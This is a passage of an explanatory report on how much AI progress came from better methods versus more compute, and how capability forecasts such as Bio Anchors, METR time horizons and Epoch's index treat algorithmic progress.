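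If the best model on New Year's Day combines recurrent layers with full attention, as K3 does, Frankle could point to the attention and Rush to the recurrent layers, which descend from the work he was betting on. Outsiders might not know that this had happened, because the leading American companies do not publish their architectures. In March 2026 Lambert put the chance that at least one of the three leading closed models used recurrent layers at about even, and called this a total guess. Frankle still looks more likely to win, because every leading hybrid has kept some full attention and the transformer's overall design. One trader on Manifold gave up on Rush's side because researchers seemed to be working on reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO instead of architecture.

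### What the history supports

If deep learning means a way of setting weights, it has hardly changed since 1989, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* still describes every LLM as perceptrons (the simple learning units of the 1950s) "all the way down". Architecture has changed more, but slowly and mostly through changes to individual parts of the network. Residual connections, normalization, experts and the new recurrent layers let developers build networks that are deeper, bigger or able to take in longer texts. In the controlled trials at Google and Tencent, new proposals usually failed. A supporter of the fixed-technique view can fairly say that forecasters should give little weight to a published improvement until someone else has reproduced it at a larger scale.

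Changes in how networks are trained support the view that deep learning is a changing family of methods. In 1989 a network learned from examples that people had labelled. Developers have since added raw text, human preferences and answers that a computer can check, and each provided a new source of improvement. Someone watching only the architecture would have missed several of these changes. For example, in an interview eight weeks before ChatGPT's release in 2022, Rush correctly said that little in the transformer's core had changed, but ChatGPT's novelty lay largely in its training.

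Architecture has changed as well as training. Pretraining on the whole web, for example, would have been far slower without attention, which was a change of architecture. Nobody scaled plain text predictors built on GPT-2's recipe up to 2026 levels, because better recipes were available, so nobody knows whether or where such a model would have stalled. Developers may have needed the newer methods to get past a limit, or those methods may only have reduced the compute needed to reach abilities that the old recipe would have reached anyway.

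## How much progress came from new methods rather than more computing power?

Between 2014 and 2023, developers of language models increased their training compute about a millionfold and repeatedly changed their methods. To separate the two effects, researchers estimate how much extra compute an old method would have needed to match a new one. The more it would have needed, the stronger the case that deep learning is a changing family of methods rather than one fixed technique that improved mainly by growing. Published estimates range from less than a doubling each year to a factor of about sixty, partly because researchers measure different things.

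### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to match an old method's result. Olmo Hybrid, for example, matched Olmo 3 with about half the compute, so its gain was about 2. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain. A developer with ten times as much compute as before and a method with a gain of 2 can do what the old method would have done with twenty times the compute.

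*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from a new method as a function of scale. Suppose the old method reaches some loss with compute C, and the new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C). Then f(C) is the gain at that scale. If f(C) is the same for every C, a gain of 2 in a small test will still be 2 in the largest training run. If f(C) changes with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a small test can be badly misleading about the gain in a large run.

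Scaling laws explain how this can happen. Call the part of the loss above the floor the reducible error. Let it be a·C^(−p) for the old method and b·C^(−q) for the new one, and let C′ be the compute with which the new method matches the old. Then

b·C′^(−q) = a·C^(−p)

and solving for C′ gives

gain = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q)

When the exponents p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every value of C. When q is larger, the new method's error falls faster, so the gain grows with C as long as both curves hold.

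Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.06, q = 0.08, and the gain is 2 at 10^18 FLOP. Then p/q is 0.75, so the gain grows as the fourth root of compute, and 10,000 times more compute makes it ten times larger.

| Compute with the old method | Gain | Compute with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP | 0.2 | 5 × 10^14 FLOP |
| 10^18 FLOP | 2 | 5 × 10^17 FLOP |
| 10^22 FLOP | 20 | 5 × 10^20 FLOP |

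At 10^14 FLOP, the new method is five times worse than the old one, so a laboratory that tried it only at that scale would probably drop it. If a laboratory adopted the method and then quadrupled its compute each year, the gain from the method would rise by 41 percent a year, even if the laboratory developed no other new methods.

### The early estimates

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet. To match it, a network had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of ImageNet photographs. EfficientNet, a convolutional network from 2019, did this with 44 times less compute than AlexNet had used in 2012. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much calculation per pass. This means efficiency doubled about every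 16 months. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years. In translation, the 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system with 61 times less compute.

Hernandez and Brown put the 44-fold gain down to several ingredients, including residual connections, normalization and layers with fewer connections. But the number depends on where one draws the finishing line. AlexNet was almost as accurate after 62 passes through the data as after the full 90, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows how far the choice of target can matter. The compute needed to get 60 percent of images right on the first guess halved about every eight months, while for 88 percent accuracy it halved in less than one. Hernandez and Brown themselves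 thought that 44 might be a large underestimate, because the count starts at AlexNet and gives no credit for the advance that AlexNet itself made. (A well-known forecast of 2020 relied on their rate and assumed too little progress.)

For language, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law with time built into it:

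loss = A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and t is the date in years. The factors e^(gt) and e^(ht) increase the effective number of weights and training tokens for newer models. From the fitted growth rates, Ho and colleagues calculated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. On that trend, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023.

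Even so, physical compute grew more. A millionfold increase in physical compute and a 22,000-fold gain from better methods multiply to a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute, and physical compute contributed a little under two-thirds of that on a logarithmic scale. When Ho and colleagues instead compared pairs of models, they credited 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to larger models and datasets. The estimate most often cited for fast progress in methods therefore also supports the view that most of the progress came from scale.

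The 22,000 is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000. Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text. Their formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one date. The laboratories with the most compute often have the best methods too, so the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed this out, and Anson Ho, the first author, accepted in an overview for the research institute Epoch AI that the true rate of growth could be as much as nine times slower.

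### Experiments on small models

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one part at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most parts made little difference. Normalizing the numbers before each block instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and the SwiGLU units that Narang and colleagues had also found useful reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Different schedules for the learning rate changed the result by less than 5 percent.

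The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues put four old parts back at once, which gave them something close to the transformer of 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of about 3.5, but they measured 1.33. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the older recurrent network, and measured a factor of 7.9 instead of the predicted 21.7. They attribute this to parts working best with others of their own period, as a Model T engine would do worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Combining the gains claimed in separate papers will therefore give too large a total.

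Gundlach and colleagues then added rough estimates from other research for improvements they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brought the total to 76, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

Scale-dependent improvements could account for most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of similar sizes, and fitted a scaling law to each family. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. For the step from LSTM to transformer, p/q is about 0.75, as in the invented case above, so 10,000 times more compute makes the gain about ten times larger. The improvements since 2017 moved the transformer's curve without making it much steeper.

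Gundlach and colleagues found another improvement whose benefit depends on scale. It changed how developers divide compute between model size and training data, without adding a new component. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with more compute to use most of it for bigger models. With 100 times the compute, their rule gives a model about 29 times larger, trained on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, a DeepMind team corrected this rule with a model called Chinchilla and recommended increasing model size and data by similar factors. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the benefit of switching to the newer rule is small at 10^20 FLOP and grows quickly above that.

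They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of a leading model in 2023.

| Step | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a 2017-style transformer | 352 | 72% |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The total is within a factor of seven of Ho and colleagues' estimate. The gain would have been far lower for small models, perhaps only 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. That is less than the 32-fold gain expected from a decade of better chips under Moore's law.

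### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

These numbers depend heavily on how the LSTM curve is extrapolated. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the table extends their curve by a factor of more than 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total gain with the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25 percent smaller or larger than they measured. If the new curve still has to pass through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. Without that condition, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930, twice the present figure.

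The exponents themselves are also uncertain. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Their experiments may also understate the gap, because the training sequences were 128 tokens long and a transformer's advantage over a recurrent network is probably greater on long texts.

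The remaining 12 percent may also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assigned mixture-of-experts layers a constant gain of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. The estimated gain is 7 at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20 at only 10^20 FLOP in the other. If either is right, at least one invention since 2017 has also made the curve steeper, which would cast doubt on Liu and Gore's claim that all current LLMs share the same exponents.

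The finding that the transformer's gain grows with scale is much better supported than the figure of 352. Gundlach and colleagues observed the growth directly within the range they tested, and other researchers had earlier found steeper scaling curves for transformers than for LSTMs in speech recognition.

Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at a factor of only 7.2, although they were also considering very large models. They assumed that the transformer lowered the reducible error by a fixed percentage, and they used the same exponents for it as for older networks. If the transformer's advantage actually grew with model size, they would probably have attributed the extra gain to the passage of time.

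### One series of models, two rates of progress

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress can depend on which older model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, in which each year's model uses more compute than the last and nothing else changes. The gain grows by about 63 percent a year when each model is compared with an LSTM that would match its performance. When the comparison is with an ordinary transformer, the gain stays at a factor of 2, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

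Both calculations are correct. The LSTM's disadvantage grows with scale, while the ordinary transformer's stays the same. Making a model bigger therefore increases its lead over the LSTM, even when the developer has learned nothing new. A claim such as "methods improve threefold a year" means little unless we know which old method was used for comparison and whether compute was growing at the time.

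This matters for forecasting what would happen if compute stopped growing. A rate measured against LSTMs makes progress in methods look independent of compute, as if it would continue. In the imagined series, that progress would stop at once. In reality, researchers would still find some improvements, but possibly far fewer than past rates suggest.

### Progress in a few large steps

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that methods have improved less smoothly than the usual exponential curves suggest, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. A smooth trend doesn't count against this conclusion, because a single invention whose benefit grows with scale will produce one as developers gradually add compute. Ho and colleagues' data weakly support the conclusion. They compared rates of progress before and after different dates and found a pronounced difference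 only at the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. They warn that their data could not reliably detect smaller changes.

This account gives the fixed-technique view some support, but only until the next large step in methods. If the four upgrades that Gundlach and colleagues reversed were worth only a factor of 1.33, then today's transformer is much the same tool as the one of 2017, and extending its curve is a reasonable way to judge its prospects. By 2023, a 2016 forecast that extended the LSTM's curve in the same way would have been wrong about the compute needed by a factor in the hundreds.

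Two large steps in eleven years support the changing-family view less than they may seem to. They are too few to estimate how often such steps occur, and one of them corrected a mistaken rule about how to use an existing architecture. A forecaster can reasonably allow for another large step without knowing when to expect it.

Researchers disagree about how easy it would be to recognise a new method whose benefits depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues worry that such a method may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in the small experiments that most researchers can afford. Forethought argues that it becomes easier to notice as compute grows. For example, if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built version would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at the scale of today's models. On that argument, more compute helps people discover new methods as well as benefit from them.

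### Better data

More recent estimates of the yearly gain are much higher than the early ones.

| Source | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | compute to match an LSTM's loss, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | compute to reach a given loss on text | 2.8 |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's best guess for all training | 10 (80% range 2 to 50) |

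MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate. It tracks the least compute any model has so far needed to reach each level on an index of capability tests, and finds that this amount halves every two months.

The estimates differ partly because the higher ones rely on tests of ability, such as exam questions, instead of the loss on ordinary text. A developer can raise a model's exam scores by training it on material that resembles the exam, which may do little to help it predict an encyclopedia article. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also makes the required compute look smaller, because researchers usually count only the compute used by the small model.

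In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge suggests training old and new methods on both old and new datasets, with the same compute, to see whether the change in methods or the change in data helps more.

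Researchers published such an experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open model recipe and one open dataset, then trained small models on different combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Replacing GPT-2's recipe with the recipe for Ai2's OLMo 2 gave a compute-equivalent gain of 3.7. Replacing OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, with UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection, gave a gain of 12.0. Making both changes together gave a gain of about 15, less than the 44 that results from multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also found that combined improvements achieved less than their product.

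The experiment starts in 2019, after the largest architectural step, so every model in it was a transformer. Its result is therefore compatible with the finding that the transformer accounts for most of the gain since 2012. The experiment may also overstate the value of data for large models. Removing poor text helps a small network because it can store little, but a large one can absorb more of everything. Forethought cites a paper claiming that the benefit of filtering disappears with enough compute. Many architectural changes were meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that cannot appear in small runs.

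These results support the changing-family view, because data is part of the training recipe and a better dataset changes that recipe. They fit the fixed-technique view nearly as well, because the same technique can produce a better model when it is trained on better data. Ho notes that models improved during the year before his overview although training compute grew little. Scale dependence cannot explain that improvement, and better data is the more likely cause.

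It is unclear how long data can keep contributing at this rate. Most of the datasets in the September experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much. Developers now pay experts to write examples and build practice environments for reinforcement learning. Millidge thinks covering every human skill this way would be slow and very expensive, and he has lengthened his own AGI timeline somewhat. A commenter on his essay replied that companies could keep doing this one skill at a time until they had automated most jobs.

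### What reasoning training was worth

None of the experiments above covers the training that produced reasoning models. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated its effect in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the test scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pretraining compute, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match the reasoning model o1. On a set of difficult science questions, it would need about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, the model that o1 was probably built on. Across several tests and models, their central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the training compute.

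That would make it one of the largest single improvements on record, and it arrived at about the time several measures of capability began to rise faster, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. But much of the gain comes from using more compute when the model answers. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they assumed to be the same model with reasoning training added, and tested the newer model with its long working switched on and off. The training and the longer working contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10 would mean a factor of roughly three from each. With long working switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so a developer that saves money on training pays more for every answer.

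The gain also varies by subject. Reasoning models did far better than their predecessors in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but improved little at creative writing or at guessing where someone took a photograph. Ho and Berg found essentially no benefit on about a tenth of the tests they examined. They consider their overall figure highly uncertain because they had few models and had to guess which ones were related.

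The o1 model is a harder case for the fixed-technique view than better data or a rearranged transformer, because it changed the training objective while keeping nearly the same architecture. Someone who extended the curve for ordinary pretraining in early 2024 would have expected gains like o1's to require a model with ten times the compute, but o1 appeared that September. Gundlach and colleagues end their study in 2023, so their account of a few large steps doesn't include o1.

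### When the gain has no number

A compute-equivalent gain is finite only if the old method could have reached the same result with enough compute. If an old method's loss can never fall below 2.0 and a new method reaches 1.95, the gain is infinite. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this case in their definition, but in practice they use the same minimum loss, 1.9, for LSTMs and transformers. Ho and Berg assume that more pretraining would have kept raising GPT-4o's scores. They also point out that the world may not have enough text for some of the hypothetical training runs their method implies.

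Such assumptions are reasonable for the loss on ordinary text, but much less so for new abilities. Hernandez and Brown guess that a scaled-up version of DeepMind's Atari-playing network could easily have needed a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, to play Go as well, but nobody has tried. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* separates out training from human feedback, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and the ability to handle images, as changes that one cannot really express as efficiency. For example, no amount of extra training would let a model that accepts only text describe a photograph.

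## What do capability forecasts assume about the methods in use?

A compute-equivalent gain describes a method that already exists, but people who forecast AI for 2035 must also allow for methods that nobody has invented yet. Some assume that developers will keep using today's methods, some assume that methods will improve at a steady rate, and others extrapolate the trend in past results without considering which methods produced them.

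### Four ways to forecast

The simplest capability forecasts extend a scaling law. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss this way, using models trained with a thousandth of the compute or less. Such a forecast assumes that the architecture and training recipe stay fixed, so a new method makes it out of date. In the formula L = E + A·C^(−a), where L is loss and C is compute, the new method might reduce A, increase a or lower the floor E, and nobody can tell which from the old curve. The forecast also covers only loss, so someone still has to judge what a model with that loss could do.

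A forecaster using an effective-compute model estimates how much compute AGI would take with today's methods, assumes a rate at which better methods will make each FLOP more useful, and calculates when developers will have enough. New methods count as extra compute, so they bring the forecast date closer only if they arrive faster than assumed. Tom Davidson built such a model for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. He stated its main assumption, that AGI will come from improving and scaling up the current paradigm, without anyone needing to discover a new one. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise calls compute scaling the key to AI progress, though it also counts algorithmic innovations and data as important.

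Other forecasters extend a trend in measured capability, such as the time horizon calculated by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, or Epoch's Capabilities Index. They don't need to know how the models work. The slope of the trend already reflects every ingredient developers added during the period, so extending it assumes they will keep finding ingredients that help about as much and as often. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes an even simpler version, which extends the trend in revenue. Leading AI companies earned roughly $20 billion a year in late 2025, and their revenue was multiplying by about 4.1 each year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this calculation some weight, but every earlier fast-growing industry eventually levelled off.

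Forecasts can also rely on expert opinion. Each expert has a private view of which methods are coming, and a new method changes the forecast only if the expert thinks it matters. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The answers also changed a great deal when the survey asked how likely AI was by a given year instead of asking for the year by which it would reach a given probability. We can learn little from such answers about what the respondents assumed about methods.

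### How METR and Epoch measure capability

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take anywhere from seconds to many hours. It has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β·(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ turns the result into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's time horizon. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the model would succeed at about 77 percent of 15-minute tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks, and its horizon for 80 percent success would be about 12 minutes. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, and the model may finish them much faster.

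Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project points out two flaws in METR's time horizon measurements. The people METR timed on the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on the shorter ones. Also, a model that improves only on short tasks can end up with a shorter horizon, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and may fall to 50% success at a shorter task length. Kokotajlo guesses that neither flaw matters much in practice.

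Epoch's index has to solve a different problem. Old models score close to zero on new tests and new models score close to 100 percent on old ones, so no single test can compare models many years apart. Epoch assumes that each model has one level of ability C, and that each test has a difficulty D and a steepness s:

score = σ(s·(C − D))

A computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once. Models that took both an old and a new test make the two tests comparable, just as common opponents let us compare chess players who have never played each other. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026 Epoch reported that it was switching to a Bayesian model, which combines the scores with prior assumptions about likely values.

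Neither formula includes compute, data or architecture. This lets METR and Epoch compare models built in very different ways, but readers cannot tell from the result whether a model improved because its developer spent more or because someone had a good idea. A single number also hides uneven progress. Reasoning training, for example, helped far more with mathematics than with creative writing.

### Bio Anchors step by step

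The best-known effective-compute forecast is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors. It forecasts when AI will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That would probably require a system about as capable as a person. Scott Alexander went through her calculation in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

Cotra began with the human brain, which has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each synapse passes on roughly one signal a second. If each signal counts as one floating-point operation, the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Cotra assumed that engineers would be ten times less efficient than nature, which raised the estimate to 10^16. A network performing that many operations a second, at about ten per weight, would have 10^15 weights, compared with about 10^11 in GPT-3.

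Cotra then used scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to train such a network. The answer depends on how long the network must work before it gets feedback on how well it did, which may be minutes for a short exercise and years for founding a company. Since nobody knew which length applied, she used three values. She also made three estimates based on other biological quantities. For one, based on a human childhood, she multiplied the brain's 10^15 operations a second by about a billion seconds. For another, based on evolution, she estimated the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that ever lived, treating them all as nematode worms because worms are so numerous.

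| Basis of the estimate | Training compute with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10^30 FLOP | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, slower feedback | 10^33 FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, very slow feedback | 10^36 FLOP | 15% |
| One human childhood | 10^24 FLOP | 5% |
| All of animal evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| Network with as many weights as the genome has information | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |

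The weights in Cotra's forecast add up to only 90 percent. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* notes that Cotra also allows for the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough with 2020 methods.

The remaining steps turn the compute requirement into a date. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone could pay. Cotra expected the gap to close as better methods halved the compute needed every two to three years, chips halved the price of compute every two and a half years, and developers spent more. She assumed the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years. From these assumptions she estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

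### The rate for better methods

Cotra distinguished steady progress in methods, where researchers gradually improve architectures and learning algorithms, from breakthroughs that make an impossible or absurdly expensive task broadly feasible. The halving time of two to three years applies to steady progress.

She also considered entirely different routes to transformative AI. By the time one known route becomes affordable, she argued, someone may well have taken it or found a cheaper one. Her dates would then be too late, especially for years as distant as 2075. For the next few years, she expected her dates to be too early, because developers might be able to afford the compute but lack the data or testing they needed. She decided to treat the result as a rough central estimate. Readers of the headline date could easily miss that it depends on this judgment about unknown methods as well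 as on the arithmetic.

For the steady rate, Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image classifiers. She knew of one other systematic study, from 2013, but did not examine it in detail. She then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on a narrow test like image classification, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra wrote that, of her model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

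### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about human-level AI since the 1990s, criticized the report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue between himself and earlier and later forecasters. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power an AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Of these, only the computing power people have is easy to graph. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, had predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. His forecast of supercomputer growth was off by only two years, but nobody in 2010 knew how to turn that much computing power into a mind.

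In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy replies that its model already has a term for better methods. Yudkowsky answers that the builders of AGI will use "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way", not a more efficient version of Cotra's route. If so, the compute needed to train a brain-sized network by 2020 methods is irrelevant to forecasting AGI.

Yudkowsky proposed a test using the past. If methods double in efficiency every two to three years, the methods of early 2017, before the transformer, should have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute. The methods of 2006 should have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo. He thought both predictions were plainly false. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him on GPT-2. Extending their curves to GPT-2's compute suggests that an LSTM would have needed roughly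 a hundred times as much compute as a transformer, although this extrapolates far beyond the LSTMs they trained.

Mark Xu gave a good reply to this test in a comment that Alexander quotes in *Biological Anchors*. He suggested that every algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, after which the returns fall steeply. At the scale an old algorithm was designed for, a new one may be only a little better. Its main benefit is that it keeps improving as developers add compute. Paul Christiano found a similar pattern in chess. Modern software would have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, while modern hardware would have made winning more than a thousand times cheaper. But old software could hardly reach the 2015 level, however fast the computer. Christiano concluded that how much software matters depends on which year's performance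 is the goal.

An effective-compute forecast can therefore hold even if old methods stop scaling, provided researchers find better ones at about the time they have enough compute to use them. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, stated this condition and doubted a further one, that a single smooth relation between compute and performance would hold across very different algorithms. Nobody had a good answer to her doubt. The history of language models gives the forecast some support, since the transformer arrived before LSTMs had held researchers back for long, but it is only one case.

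The direction of the error is also in dispute. Yudkowsky expected new methods to bring AGI forward, because knowledge accumulates and researchers look for the way to reach a goal that takes the fewest resources. But a missing idea can also cause delay, as it did for Moravec. Yudkowsky's example shows how hard it is to predict the next method. He used mixture-of-experts layers to illustrate how training might become cheaper, but said he did not really expect them to succeed. By 2026, leading open models such as Kimi K3 relied on them. He was right to expect some advance, but this one reduced the cost of an existing approach, which is the kind of progress Cotra's rate was meant to cover.

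### Six years later

Alexander returned to Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He checked Davidson's model, which shares many of Cotra's assumptions, against figures that John Crox compiled in 2025, mostly from Epoch's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but the updated figure is 10.7. Growth in physical compute accounts for a factor of 3.6, which matches the older total only by coincidence, and better methods account for a factor of 3.0. Cotra's halving time had implied a factor of only about 1.3 a year for methods.

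To see what this does to a date, suppose AGI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3 used. That is the distance from GPT-3's roughly 10^23 FLOP to the median requirement of 10^35 that Alexander gives in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. If effective compute grows by a factor g every year, the time needed is

years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

| Assumption | Methods, per year | Physical compute, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years needed |
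|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 22 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 18 |
| Only methods corrected | 3.0 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.0 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting the assumed rate of improvement in methods removes most of the forecast's error. Cotra assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, but that explains less than a third of the mistake in the rate. Hernandez and Brown's figure works out to about 1.7 times a year, which was also far too low for language models. Alexander argues that this is because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and methods improve much faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have a lot left to discover.

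Twenty-two years from 2020 is 2042, ten years earlier than Cotra's median. Much of the difference comes from her assumption that spending would grow more slowly after 2025. Her other figures then imply growth of only about 2.5 times a year, which moves the date to about 2049. The faster calculation is just as sensitive, because growth of 10.7 times a year until 2032 requires a training run with about three million times GPT-3's physical compute. If money, chips or electricity run short, the date will be later.

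Few people noticed in time how much depended on the assumed rate of improvement in methods. When Alexander changed the inputs in 2022, he used Hernandez and Brown's faster rate but also assumed less spending and slower chips, and the median moved later, to about 2065. The blogger Nostalgebraist did complain that the estimated rate rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that methods would improve faster, and criticised Cotra for entering the rate as a single number instead of a range.

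### How far the review vindicates the model

Alexander concludes that Cotra's expectation of smooth, measurable progress has mostly held so far and that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described has occurred. Critics of the review reply that test-time compute is such a shift. They point out that GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier numbered model had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander acknowledges a bend in the trend around 2024 but thinks it is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. Epoch's rough estimate of the gain from reasoning training supports him, since the estimated tenfold gain equals about a year of progress at the corrected rate.

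Some critics doubt that one wrong number was the real problem. They suspect that social pressure favoured a respectable date, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if she had assumed that methods improve faster. Alexander answered that she had little room to choose, since Hernandez and Brown's was essentially the only suitable study. His critics point to her 2022 update, which shortened her median to 2040 for several reasons, none of them simply faster improvement in methods. Neither side can prove what she would have forecast if she had originally used a faster rate.

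A bigger weakness is that AGI hasn't arrived, so Alexander cannot check the corrected model against the event it predicts. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives 2030, which Alexander says matches current expectations. But many people formed those expectations by looking at the same trends, so the agreement is weak evidence. The past growth rate of effective compute also does not show that 10^35 FLOP is the right target.

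The factor of 3.0 can also mislead if, as Gundlach and colleagues concluded, most of the gain from better methods grows with scale. The rates for methods and compute would then not be independent, and a forecaster who multiplied them would be too optimistic about any period when compute grows slowly.

Alexander also defends Yudkowsky's preference for earlier dates. He argues that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s, so AGI would come sooner than Cotra thought. This argument leaves out a third case, in which deep learning stalls and its replacement takes a very long time.

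### The AI Futures Model

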